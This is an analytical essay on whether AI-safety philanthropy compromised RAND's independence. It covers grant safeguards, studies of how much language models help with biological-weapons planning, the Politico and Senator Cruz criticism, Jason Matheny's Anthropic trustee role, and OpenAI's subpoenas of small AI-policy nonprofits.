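The study had only twelve teams, four using the internet alone and eight also using a model. With so few teams, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a very large effect, roughly two standard deviations, so the study could have missed a substantial benefit from the model. The exercise also tested only planning, so it could not show whether anyone could have carried out the plans in a laboratory. The researchers warned that later models might be more dangerous.

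The study is still decent evidence against donor capture. The same researchers had published a preliminary report in October 2023 that attracted alarming headlines, and a center trying to please worried donors could have published nothing further. Berger and Oehlsen cite the final paper to show that their organization funds people who disagree. They also cite another paper from a group they had funded, which found that language models could help people with little or no laboratory training develop new pathogens.

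But the disagreement was milder than it looks, because Open Philanthropy was mainly worried about what future models could do. A finding that the models of 2023 added little does not contradict that. Open Philanthropy also chose this example itself, after the result was known. Another good example it gives is a contest for essays that would influence its views on AI risk, where the top prize went to a paper that strongly challenged its thinking. A fair test would count all the studies it funded, including any that researchers abandoned.

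A colleague of the AI governance program's head collected examples of staff and grantees criticizing leading AI companies, to answer doubts that such criticism was common. The list mistakenly included two journalists at a publication the funder had never supported. The funder corrected the error, but it shows why an outsider should do this kind of counting.

### What researchers have found since

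The 2024 result is too old to use for judging current models. The following year, RAND itself published a very different assessment, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025). Brent and McKelvey examined three models from 2024 and concluded that they could guide a motivated user through difficult steps in recreating a known virus. They argued that earlier safety assessments had overestimated how much of this work depends on hands-on knowledge that people cannot put into words. Their paper analyzed the models' answers but did not test whether beginners could follow them.

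Coefficient Giving notes that GPT-5 reached OpenAI's own "High" risk threshold for biological misuse. It cites a survey in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028 if AI matched top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests. Models gained some of those abilities within months of the survey.

Laboratory evidence was less dramatic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. About 5 percent of those with access to language models completed the core series of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with language models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.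 The trial took place in the summer of 2025, so it did not test the models of late 2026, and Nevo has since warned that models can now direct remotely operated laboratories without human help.

RAND's published conclusions moved from reassuring to worrying while the models improved. An honest institution would have changed its conclusions this way, but one captured by its donors would also have become more worried as they did. The 2024 study is better evidence about RAND's independence than the 2025 paper, because a worried donor had less reason to welcome the 2024 findings.

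### Terms that protect researchers

A donor who wants reliable answers can give up some power in the grant agreement. The most important term is the research center's right to publish without the donor's approval. A donor to RAND's AI center, for example, can leave the final decision on publication to RAND. This right prevents a donor from suppressing a finished report, but it does not help if nobody started the report or if its author toned it down in the hope of another grant.

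A funder or host sometimes has to check research for secrets before publication. The agreement can list what the reviewer may remove, set a deadline for the review and let the researchers say publicly when they think a cut was unjustified. METR's new terms at Anthropic include a similar right to object publicly. Readers still cannot see what was removed, so they have to decide which side to believe.

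Researchers running an experiment can commit in advance to a question, a method and a publication date. A donor who hoped RAND's teams would produce frightening plans could not then suppress the result when they failed to. This protects a study with a clear outcome strongly, but is hard to apply to an essay about what Congress should do. The donor also still chooses which experiments to pay for.

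Longer grants reduce the pressure on a group to please its funder, especially if the funder pays several years in advance and promises a year's notice before leaving. After Good Ventures' announcement in 2024, a group could have used that year to find other donors. But the pressure returns as the grant nears its end, and a fixed commitment makes it harder for the donor to stop paying for bad work.

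An organization can limit the share of its budget that comes from one source. Many of the groups that Coefficient Giving rates most highly want only a minority of their money to come from a single funder such as Good Ventures. With a limit of half, a group that raises $800,000 elsewhere can take at most $800,000 from its largest donor, so each additional dollar from someone else can allow it to accept another from the main funder. But the limit can make funding look more diverse than it is, because Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 individual donors who give significant amounts to AI safety, and five of them could support the same group on the same grantmaker's advice.

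A gift agreement can help protect a program from a change of president by naming the subject and requiring the program director's consent before anyone moves the money. These terms could not force a new president to value the work or raise more money for it, and they would make the gift less flexible.

Disclosure is easier, and RAND already practices it in part. It names its larger donors once a year and includes funding statements in its reports. But readers cannot identify the donors from a statement that gifts and operating income paid for a study. RAND could name any donor who supplied more than, for example, a tenth of a study's budget. Readers could then look for a pattern across studies, although they still would not know what any one study would have concluded with different funding.

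Sponsors can also loosen their own control. The Department of Defense lets FFRDCs do independent research on emerging problems that may matter to it, so a center could examine risks from military AI that no office had asked about. But the sponsor monitors the research and later decides whether to renew the center's agreement.

The research questions hardest to protect from a funder's influence are those that researchers decide not to propose. A center could record the projects it rejects, with its reasons, and let outside reviewers read the list every year. The reviewers would notice if most of the rejected projects would have annoyed the same funder. They would still miss ideas that researchers never wrote down, so they should also interview researchers who have left and no longer need the funder's money.

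## What happened when the funding became public

Grant terms can protect RAND's researchers from a donor, but they do little to protect RAND's reputation once a newspaper reports who the donor is. A newspaper did so in December 2023, eight months after Open Philanthropy's first large gift, and the criticism has continued into 2026. Independent AI safety organizations have also had trouble over their funding, and some of that trouble came from an AI company.

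### A private priority in a neutral voice

Officials trust RAND partly because they assume it doesn't favor a particular answer. Decades of taxpayer-funded contracts built most of that trust. A donor who pays RAND to hire people with a certain view of AI benefits from that trust without having earned it. If RAND then proposes text for an executive order, the donor's priority can become federal policy without voters, or even most officials, noticing where it came from. Someone can object to this and still agree that AI might help a terrorist start a pandemic. The objection is to this way of influencing policy, because the next donor could use it for something worse.

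Supporters of the gifts can test their view by imagining that the founder of a chip company gave RAND $16 million in a year, and that RAND staff then sent the White House draft rules loosening export controls on chips. Most people in AI safety would call that a scandal, even if every sentence of the draft were defensible. Unlike Good Ventures, the founder would stand to profit, but donors without a profit motive can also be wrong.

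An AI researcher made a sharper version of this charge to Politico, in remarks that Liberty Nation, a partisan news site, later quoted. The researcher said RAND had gone from a "technical assistance operation" to an "influence operation" by being the "initial recommender" of key provisions, rather than helping the administration carry out its own priorities. This charge depends heavily on who raised the ideas first. If officials had already decided to make developers report on their models and asked RAND how to word the rule, a donor's priorities had less chance to shape it. RAND has said that its researchers were responding to requests, and the White House had obtained similar promises from AI companies before the order. The researcher's description is therefore probably too strong, though RAND may well have been the first to suggest some of the details.

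The objection applies much less to an advocacy group like CAIP. Congressional aides knew what CAIP wanted because it told them, and they could discount its advice accordingly.

### The Politico report

Brendan Bordelon's Politico article, "Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role in Biden's AI Order," came out in mid-December 2023. It linked the more than $15 million that Open Philanthropy had given RAND that year to RAND's part in drafting Executive Order 14110. According to VentureBeat, it also described Jason Matheny and Jeff Alstott as well-known effective altruists.

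Some of the criticism came from inside RAND. Politico reported on a recorded staff meeting at which employees objected to the influence of effective altruism, and The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* also mentions internal accusations that RAND was pushing the movement's agenda. It is unclear how many of RAND's nearly 2,000 employees agreed. But the objectors knew the institution and had a stake in its reputation, which researchers who study schools or Army logistics rely on as much as those who study AI.

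RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday replied that RAND exists to research important topics and share what it finds, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023). Sella Nevo told VentureBeat that nobody should be surprised by the personal ties, because effective altruists were until recently one of the main groups working on AI safety, and anyone who had been in the field for long had probably met some. That explains the ties well, but it doesn't address the drafts. An official deciding how much weight to give RAND's text might still want to know who had paid for the work.

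VentureBeat's article is also a small example of how exposure can change the way people read research. Its reporter had just published a story on protecting model weights, based partly on an interview with Nevo about RAND's report on the subject. After reading Politico, the reporter looked up the report's five authors, found that all had strong connections to effective altruism and that Open Philanthropy was among the funders, and wrote a second article about having missed this. The report's technical analysis hadn't changed, but the reporter now thought readers needed to know about the authors' beliefs. An AI policy expert quoted in the article said that policy people were wrong to assume AI was free of ideological agendas.

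### The House letter to NIST

On 14 December, just before the Politico article, three Democrats and three Republicans on the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. The agency was setting up its AI Safety Institute, which would be able to give grants to outside groups. The members worried about the quality of what those groups would produce. They wrote that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and had not been revised in response to expert criticism, and they asked for a briefing on how NIST would choose grantees.

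DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) presents the letter as a response to RAND's influence on NIST. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) quotes the letter at some length without mentioning RAND, and the quoted passages are about AI safety research in general. The members may have had RAND in mind, but their complaint would fit RAND poorly because it puts every research report through peer review. A new nonprofit that publishes on its own website would have found it much harder to satisfy the committee. The letter is better evidence that both parties doubted the quality of AI safety research than that the gifts had damaged RAND.

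### Senator Cruz's letter to RAND

Senator Ted Cruz had investigated the agencies first. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* (2024) announced his demand for their records on AI staff with outside employers, due by 15 July 2024. On 13 September he wrote to Matheny. He alleged that RAND had an outsized role in the executive order because of its ties to large AI companies that would benefit from the order and its earlier help with what he called the administration's censorship of social media.

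Cruz gave RAND two weeks, until 27 September. He asked for an account of RAND's role in the order, the names of everyone it had hired from the federal government since Biden signed the order, and every federal grant or contract since January 2021 that related to AI or misinformation. Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) counts five requests, including one for a list of meetings. The copy of the letter that the Senate Commerce Committee published also invites people with relevant knowledge to contact a Republican whistleblower address.

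Cruz got some of the connections right, but several were weaker than he suggested.

| Cruz's claim | How it holds up |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risk | Correct. It is the sum of the April and October gifts |
| Open Philanthropy is the "charitable arm" of companies like Anthropic and OpenAI | Wrong. Most of its money came from a Facebook fortune, though it had given OpenAI a grant and Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic |
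| Tasha McCauley, an adjunct researcher at RAND, had just left OpenAI's board | Correct, but she left after the board tried to remove the company's chief executive, so she was hardly OpenAI's representative |
| Matheny sits on the board of the Horizon Institute, which places AI fellows in government and at RAND | Cruz cited Horizon's own website |
| Matheny is one of five trustees who oversee Anthropic | Out of date by nine months |

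In the part of the letter about censorship, Cruz objected to RAND's government work, which was unrelated to AI safety donors. He cited a 2023 report that suggested tracking false information in virtual worlds, from the RAND division that runs its homeland security FFRDC. He also cited two Department of Homeland Security contracts, from 2021 and 2022, for research on misinformation. This work added to the political trouble RAND faced over the gifts. A donor who funds AI research at RAND shares in any controversy its sponsors create, whereas a new AI safety organization would have had no homeland security contracts to defend.

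RAND does not appear to have published a reply, though it may have answered Cruz privately. Cruz was the senior Republican on a committee that Democrats controlled, so he could not compel an answer by himself. He became chairman in January 2025, but President Trump rescinded the order that same month, which removed much of the reason to pursue its authors.

### Matheny's seat at Anthropic

The claim about Anthropic was potentially the most damaging. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five people with no financial interest in the company who choose some of its directors, and eventually a majority of them. Matheny was one of the first five trustees, whom Anthropic named in September 2023, so he was already serving when Biden signed the order on 30 October.

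Anthropic later wrote that Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to "preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work. A comment on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) quotes the notice. Trustees served one-year terms, and VentureBeat reported in December 2023 that his would end on the 31st, so he may simply have chosen not to continue. Either way, he had left well before Cruz wrote that he was still a trustee.

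Cruz's mistake was easy to make. He cited Anthropic's original announcement, which names Matheny and does not mention his later departure. Even Stein-Perlman, who was studying the trust closely, inferred in 2024 that Matheny was a member. Stein-Perlman then corrected the error and complained that Anthropic had not publicized the departure more widely.

The correct dates are a weaker defense of Matheny than they might seem. While RAND was advising the White House on rules for AI developers, Matheny, its president, was also helping to oversee one of them, Anthropic. Anthropic conceded when it explained his departure that this could create a conflict, and the conflict was greatest before the order, when he was still on the trust. He probably had little chance to use the position, though. It gave him no stake in the company, and the trust made what was apparently its first appointment to Anthropic's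 board, Jay Kreps, after Matheny had left.

Luke Muehlhauser's position was also awkward. He recommended the first three AI gifts to RAND, worth $18.5 million, between April 2023 and April 2024. He stayed on Anthropic's board until around May 2024, when Kreps joined and Muehlhauser left to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, according to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*. So for part of 2023, an Anthropic director was recommending gifts to RAND while RAND's president was an Anthropic trustee. VentureBeat added that Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

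Each of these ties could be innocent, since few people worked on AI risk before 2023 and many of them knew one another. None of the ties shows that Anthropic influenced RAND's advice. But a funder that wanted RAND to look independent of the AI industry could have asked someone else to recommend the gifts.

### Fox News and David Sacks

The attacks continued after the order was revoked. In September 2025, Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* warned that Matheny might obstruct President Trump's AI agenda. It drew on a speech he gave to effective altruists in 2017, when he ran the intelligence agencies' research program. He told them that government jobs offered "a lot of low-hanging fruit," that even fairly junior officials could have great influence, and that people could also affect policy by working at contractors and think tanks. An unnamed former Defense Department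 official told Fox that Matheny had since carried out a plan to infiltrate all of these places with people who shared his fears about AI.

People planning an infiltration probably wouldn't announce it in a public speech, and people in many movements encourage one another to work in government. But the speech does describe think tanks as a way for a movement to influence the government, which is what worries RAND's critics.

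RAND's spokesperson answered that Matheny values a wide range of views and wants talented young people to try public service. The spokesperson also said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting Biden's order, and that RAND's researchers provided technical expertise when policymakers asked for it. That account is compatible with Cruz's claim that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help with the order, as long as Matheny left the work to his staff.

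Two other parts of the reply would matter more to a donor. The spokesperson said AI as an existential threat is "not the lens" through which RAND approaches the subject, and stressed how much of RAND's work supported Trump's AI Action Plan, including studies of secure data centers, energy and biosecurity. RAND's AI center had already been working on most of these subjects, so the reply doesn't prove RAND changed its research. But Open Philanthropy made its gifts because of potential risks from advanced AI. A donor who cares mainly about losing control of AI could reasonably worry that RAND, under political pressure, will put more effort into the subjects it finds easiest to defend.

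In November 2025, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, attacked the donors, blaming Americans' distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex." He pointed to a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces the $1 billion figure to the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups and attributed much of their funding to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and the convicted founder of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried.

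Open Philanthropy replied that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also poses unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum share this view. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, rebutted Roytburg more directly, arguing that most people who dislike AI worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers these donors talk about. The poll is also weak evidence for Sacks's claim, since China and the United States differ in many ways besides how much AI safety donors spend in each.

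Roytburg's article does not mention RAND. The known gifts to RAND total $46 million, less than 5 percent of the $1 billion, so RAND was a small part of what Sacks was attacking. A donor who had founded an independent group instead would have been open to the same accusation.

### Did exposure hurt RAND?

Open Philanthropy kept funding RAND after the Politico report. Four months later it gave another $2.5 million and again praised Matheny's record, and that summer it gave $11 million more. Half of the $32 million in recorded AI gifts came after the report. Only $2.5 million, given in May 2025, came after Cruz's letter, though RAND has since listed gifts that Coefficient Giving recommended through another charity. RAND's contributions from all donors nearly tripled in the 2025 financial year, so other gifts more than made up for any donors the publicity drove away.

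The government kept paying too. The $452.5 million Pentagon task order that Jamison reported in July 2026 is hard to reconcile with the idea that the gifts would ruin RAND as a defense adviser. It is much weaker evidence about RAND's standing as an adviser on AI, because it covers defense policy and planning in general. The officials who need those studies may have no opinion about Matheny's friends, and a White House official could ignore everything RAND writes about AI without affecting the order.

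RAND laid off staff in October 2025, when many institutions that rely on federal money were shrinking, and nothing ties the layoffs to the controversy. Matheny kept his job. In April 2026 the Washington Examiner was still asking RAND for comment on his time in the Biden White House.

Lost influence over AI policy would be harder to see than a lost contract, because an official who stops reading RAND's reports has no reason to announce it. There are some signs that RAND kept its influence. For example, a RAND researcher spoke at NIST's data center workshop in 2026, but NIST's engineers are not the officials most likely to care about coverage in Politico or Fox. It would be more informative to count how often federal documents cited RAND's AI research each year from 2021 to 2026, and how often committees invited its AI staff to testify. Those counts could be compared with the same counts for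 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which had a witness at the same 2023 hearing as Alstott. If RAND's numbers fell after 2023 and the other center's did not, the exposure probably reduced RAND's influence. The change of president in 2025 would complicate the comparison, since it affected Matheny more than most think tank leaders.

If the controversy did discredit RAND's recommendations, the effect was brief. Several of the ideas returned in 2026 under an administration whose allies had attacked the people who promoted them.

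### OpenAI and the small critics

Independent groups also faced this kind of scrutiny. In February 2024, Bordelon followed the RAND article with one headlined "AI Doomsayers Funded by Billionaires Ramp Up Lobbying." Late that year, Cruz asked the Justice Department for information on foreign groups' political activity around AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). FedScoop reports that he criticized one policy center by name as seemingly focused on "left-wing social policy."

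The most serious case involved OpenAI and Encode, an AI policy nonprofit that had three full-time employees in 2025, when it was working on SB 53, the California AI safety law. Encode had also criticized OpenAI's plan to restructure and filed a brief supporting some of Elon Musk's arguments in his lawsuit against the company. In August, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI demanded all of Calvin's private communications about SB 53.

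NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports that OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. One was the San Francisco Foundation, which objected to the restructuring because OpenAI had built up its assets for a charitable purpose. Another was the Midas Project, a small watchdog. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public the group had spoken to about the restructuring. Particle News' *OpenAI's Subpoenas Draw Backlash From Nonprofits in Musk Lawsuit*, which summarizes other outlets' reporting, adds that some of the groups reported insurance denials and that six of the seven had no part in the Musk lawsuit.

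OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave a different account, saying that the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with a competitor and that Encode had not "fully disclosed" its funding. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Kwon also said that having a sheriff deliver a subpoena is standard, and that OpenAI had never opposed SB 53 but had only asked that it fit with other standards. OpenAI had proposed in a letter to California's governor that the state treat a company as complying with its rules if the company had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice. Calvin thought this would exempt OpenAI from much of the law.

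Asking about Musk was reasonable, at least in Encode's case, since Encode had sided with him in court. Asking for Calvin's messages about SB 53 is much harder to justify, because the bill was not at issue in the lawsuit. Johnston said he would gladly have answered a simple question about Musk's money with "man I wish."

Encode refused to hand over any documents, saying that Musk did not fund it, and as of October OpenAI had not responded. The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, which the governor signed at the end of September. Calvin waited until then to go public because he did not want the fight to distract from the bill. His account spread widely and embarrassed OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great," and Helen Toner, who had recently taken over at CSET, criticized the company's intimidation tactics.

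RAND could not easily have fought back like this. It hopes to advise every administration, so it has good reason not to start a public quarrel with a senator, and its replies to Politico and Fox were accordingly mild. A small advocacy group has less to lose from a public fight and can even gain supporters from one.

### Who bears the damage

The gifts RAND received in 2023 totaled $16 million, between 3 and 5 percent of a year's revenue depending on the revenue estimate, but they exposed the whole institution to the charge that its research was for sale. Most of the people who bore that risk, such as researchers who study schools or the Air Force, did not choose the donor and got little of the money. This is a good reason to take the staff's objections seriously, even for someone who thinks the AI research was excellent.

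RAND could also withstand the damage. It has lawyers, spokespeople and nearly eighty years of other work to point to. A legal bill of $100,000 would be about 0.02 percent of its 2025 revenue, but it would have taken two-thirds of the $150,000 that CAIP had left in May 2025. If a three-person group spends a month answering lawyers, it also has nobody left to talk to legislators. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life.

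The people who work at an independent group have at least chosen to take the risk. Encode's staff knew they were criticizing one of the richest companies in the world. If Encode had closed, its employees and its cause would have suffered, but no unrelated program would have closed with it. A donor therefore has to weigh a modest risk to many people who never agreed to it against a severe risk to a few who did.

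Some of the damage extends to every group the donor funds. After Sacks's attack, any group with money from Moskovitz or Tallinn could expect questions about it, including groups with no contact with RAND.

### Reducing the exposure in advance

Disclosure would have helped RAND only if it had covered the advice as well as the gifts. Open Philanthropy published an entry for each gift, but the public could not see what RAND was sending to the White House or who had paid for that work. RAND could have published its recommendations when it sent them and named the donors. Officials might then have asked for less help, since they often want confidential advice, but Bordelon would have had much less to reveal. Alstott's public Senate testimony caused far less trouble than the private drafts.

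Full disclosure of funding removes one justification for subpoenaing small groups. Kwon used the gaps in Encode's disclosures to justify the subpoena, and OpenAI attorney Ann O'Leary likewise described the effort as a way to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. But disclosure would not have satisfied OpenAI, which also wanted a group's conversations with journalists and lawmakers. Disclosure also exposes donors, some of whom may stop giving to avoid appearing in a lawsuit.

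Having several donors protects a group's budget better than its reputation. If one donor leaves after bad publicity, the others can keep funding the work. But Weiss-Blatt and Sacks treated Moskovitz, Tallinn and the others as a single network, so a second donor from the same movement would not have changed their minds about a group. A grant from a conservative foundation or a federal agency would help its reputation more, because it would show that people with different politics also wanted the work.

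Recusal, or staying out of decisions where one has a conflict of interest, is easy and would probably have helped RAND the most. Matheny could have declined the Anthropic position or left it before RAND began advising on the order. Open Philanthropy could have had someone other than an Anthropic director recommend the gifts. Matheny left only after the order was in force, and so few people heard he had left that a senator's staff could still get it wrong nine months later. If Matheny had no role in the order, RAND would have gained more by announcing that in 2023 than by telling Fox in 2025. Recusal would have removed the suspicion that RAND was carrying an AI company's priorities into policy, but it would not have answered the same objection about a donor's priorities.

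Small groups need legal help more than new rules about conflicts. A donor who founds an advocacy group with $5 million could set aside $200,000 for lawyers, or several donors could pay for a shared legal defense fund for all their grantees. *OpenAI #15*, a collection of statements about the subpoenas on the forum LessWrong, includes the suggestion that the nonprofits ask for a court order requiring a judge to review any further subpoenas to nonprofits before OpenAI sends them. A group with three employees is unlikely to seek such an order unless someone else pays for it.
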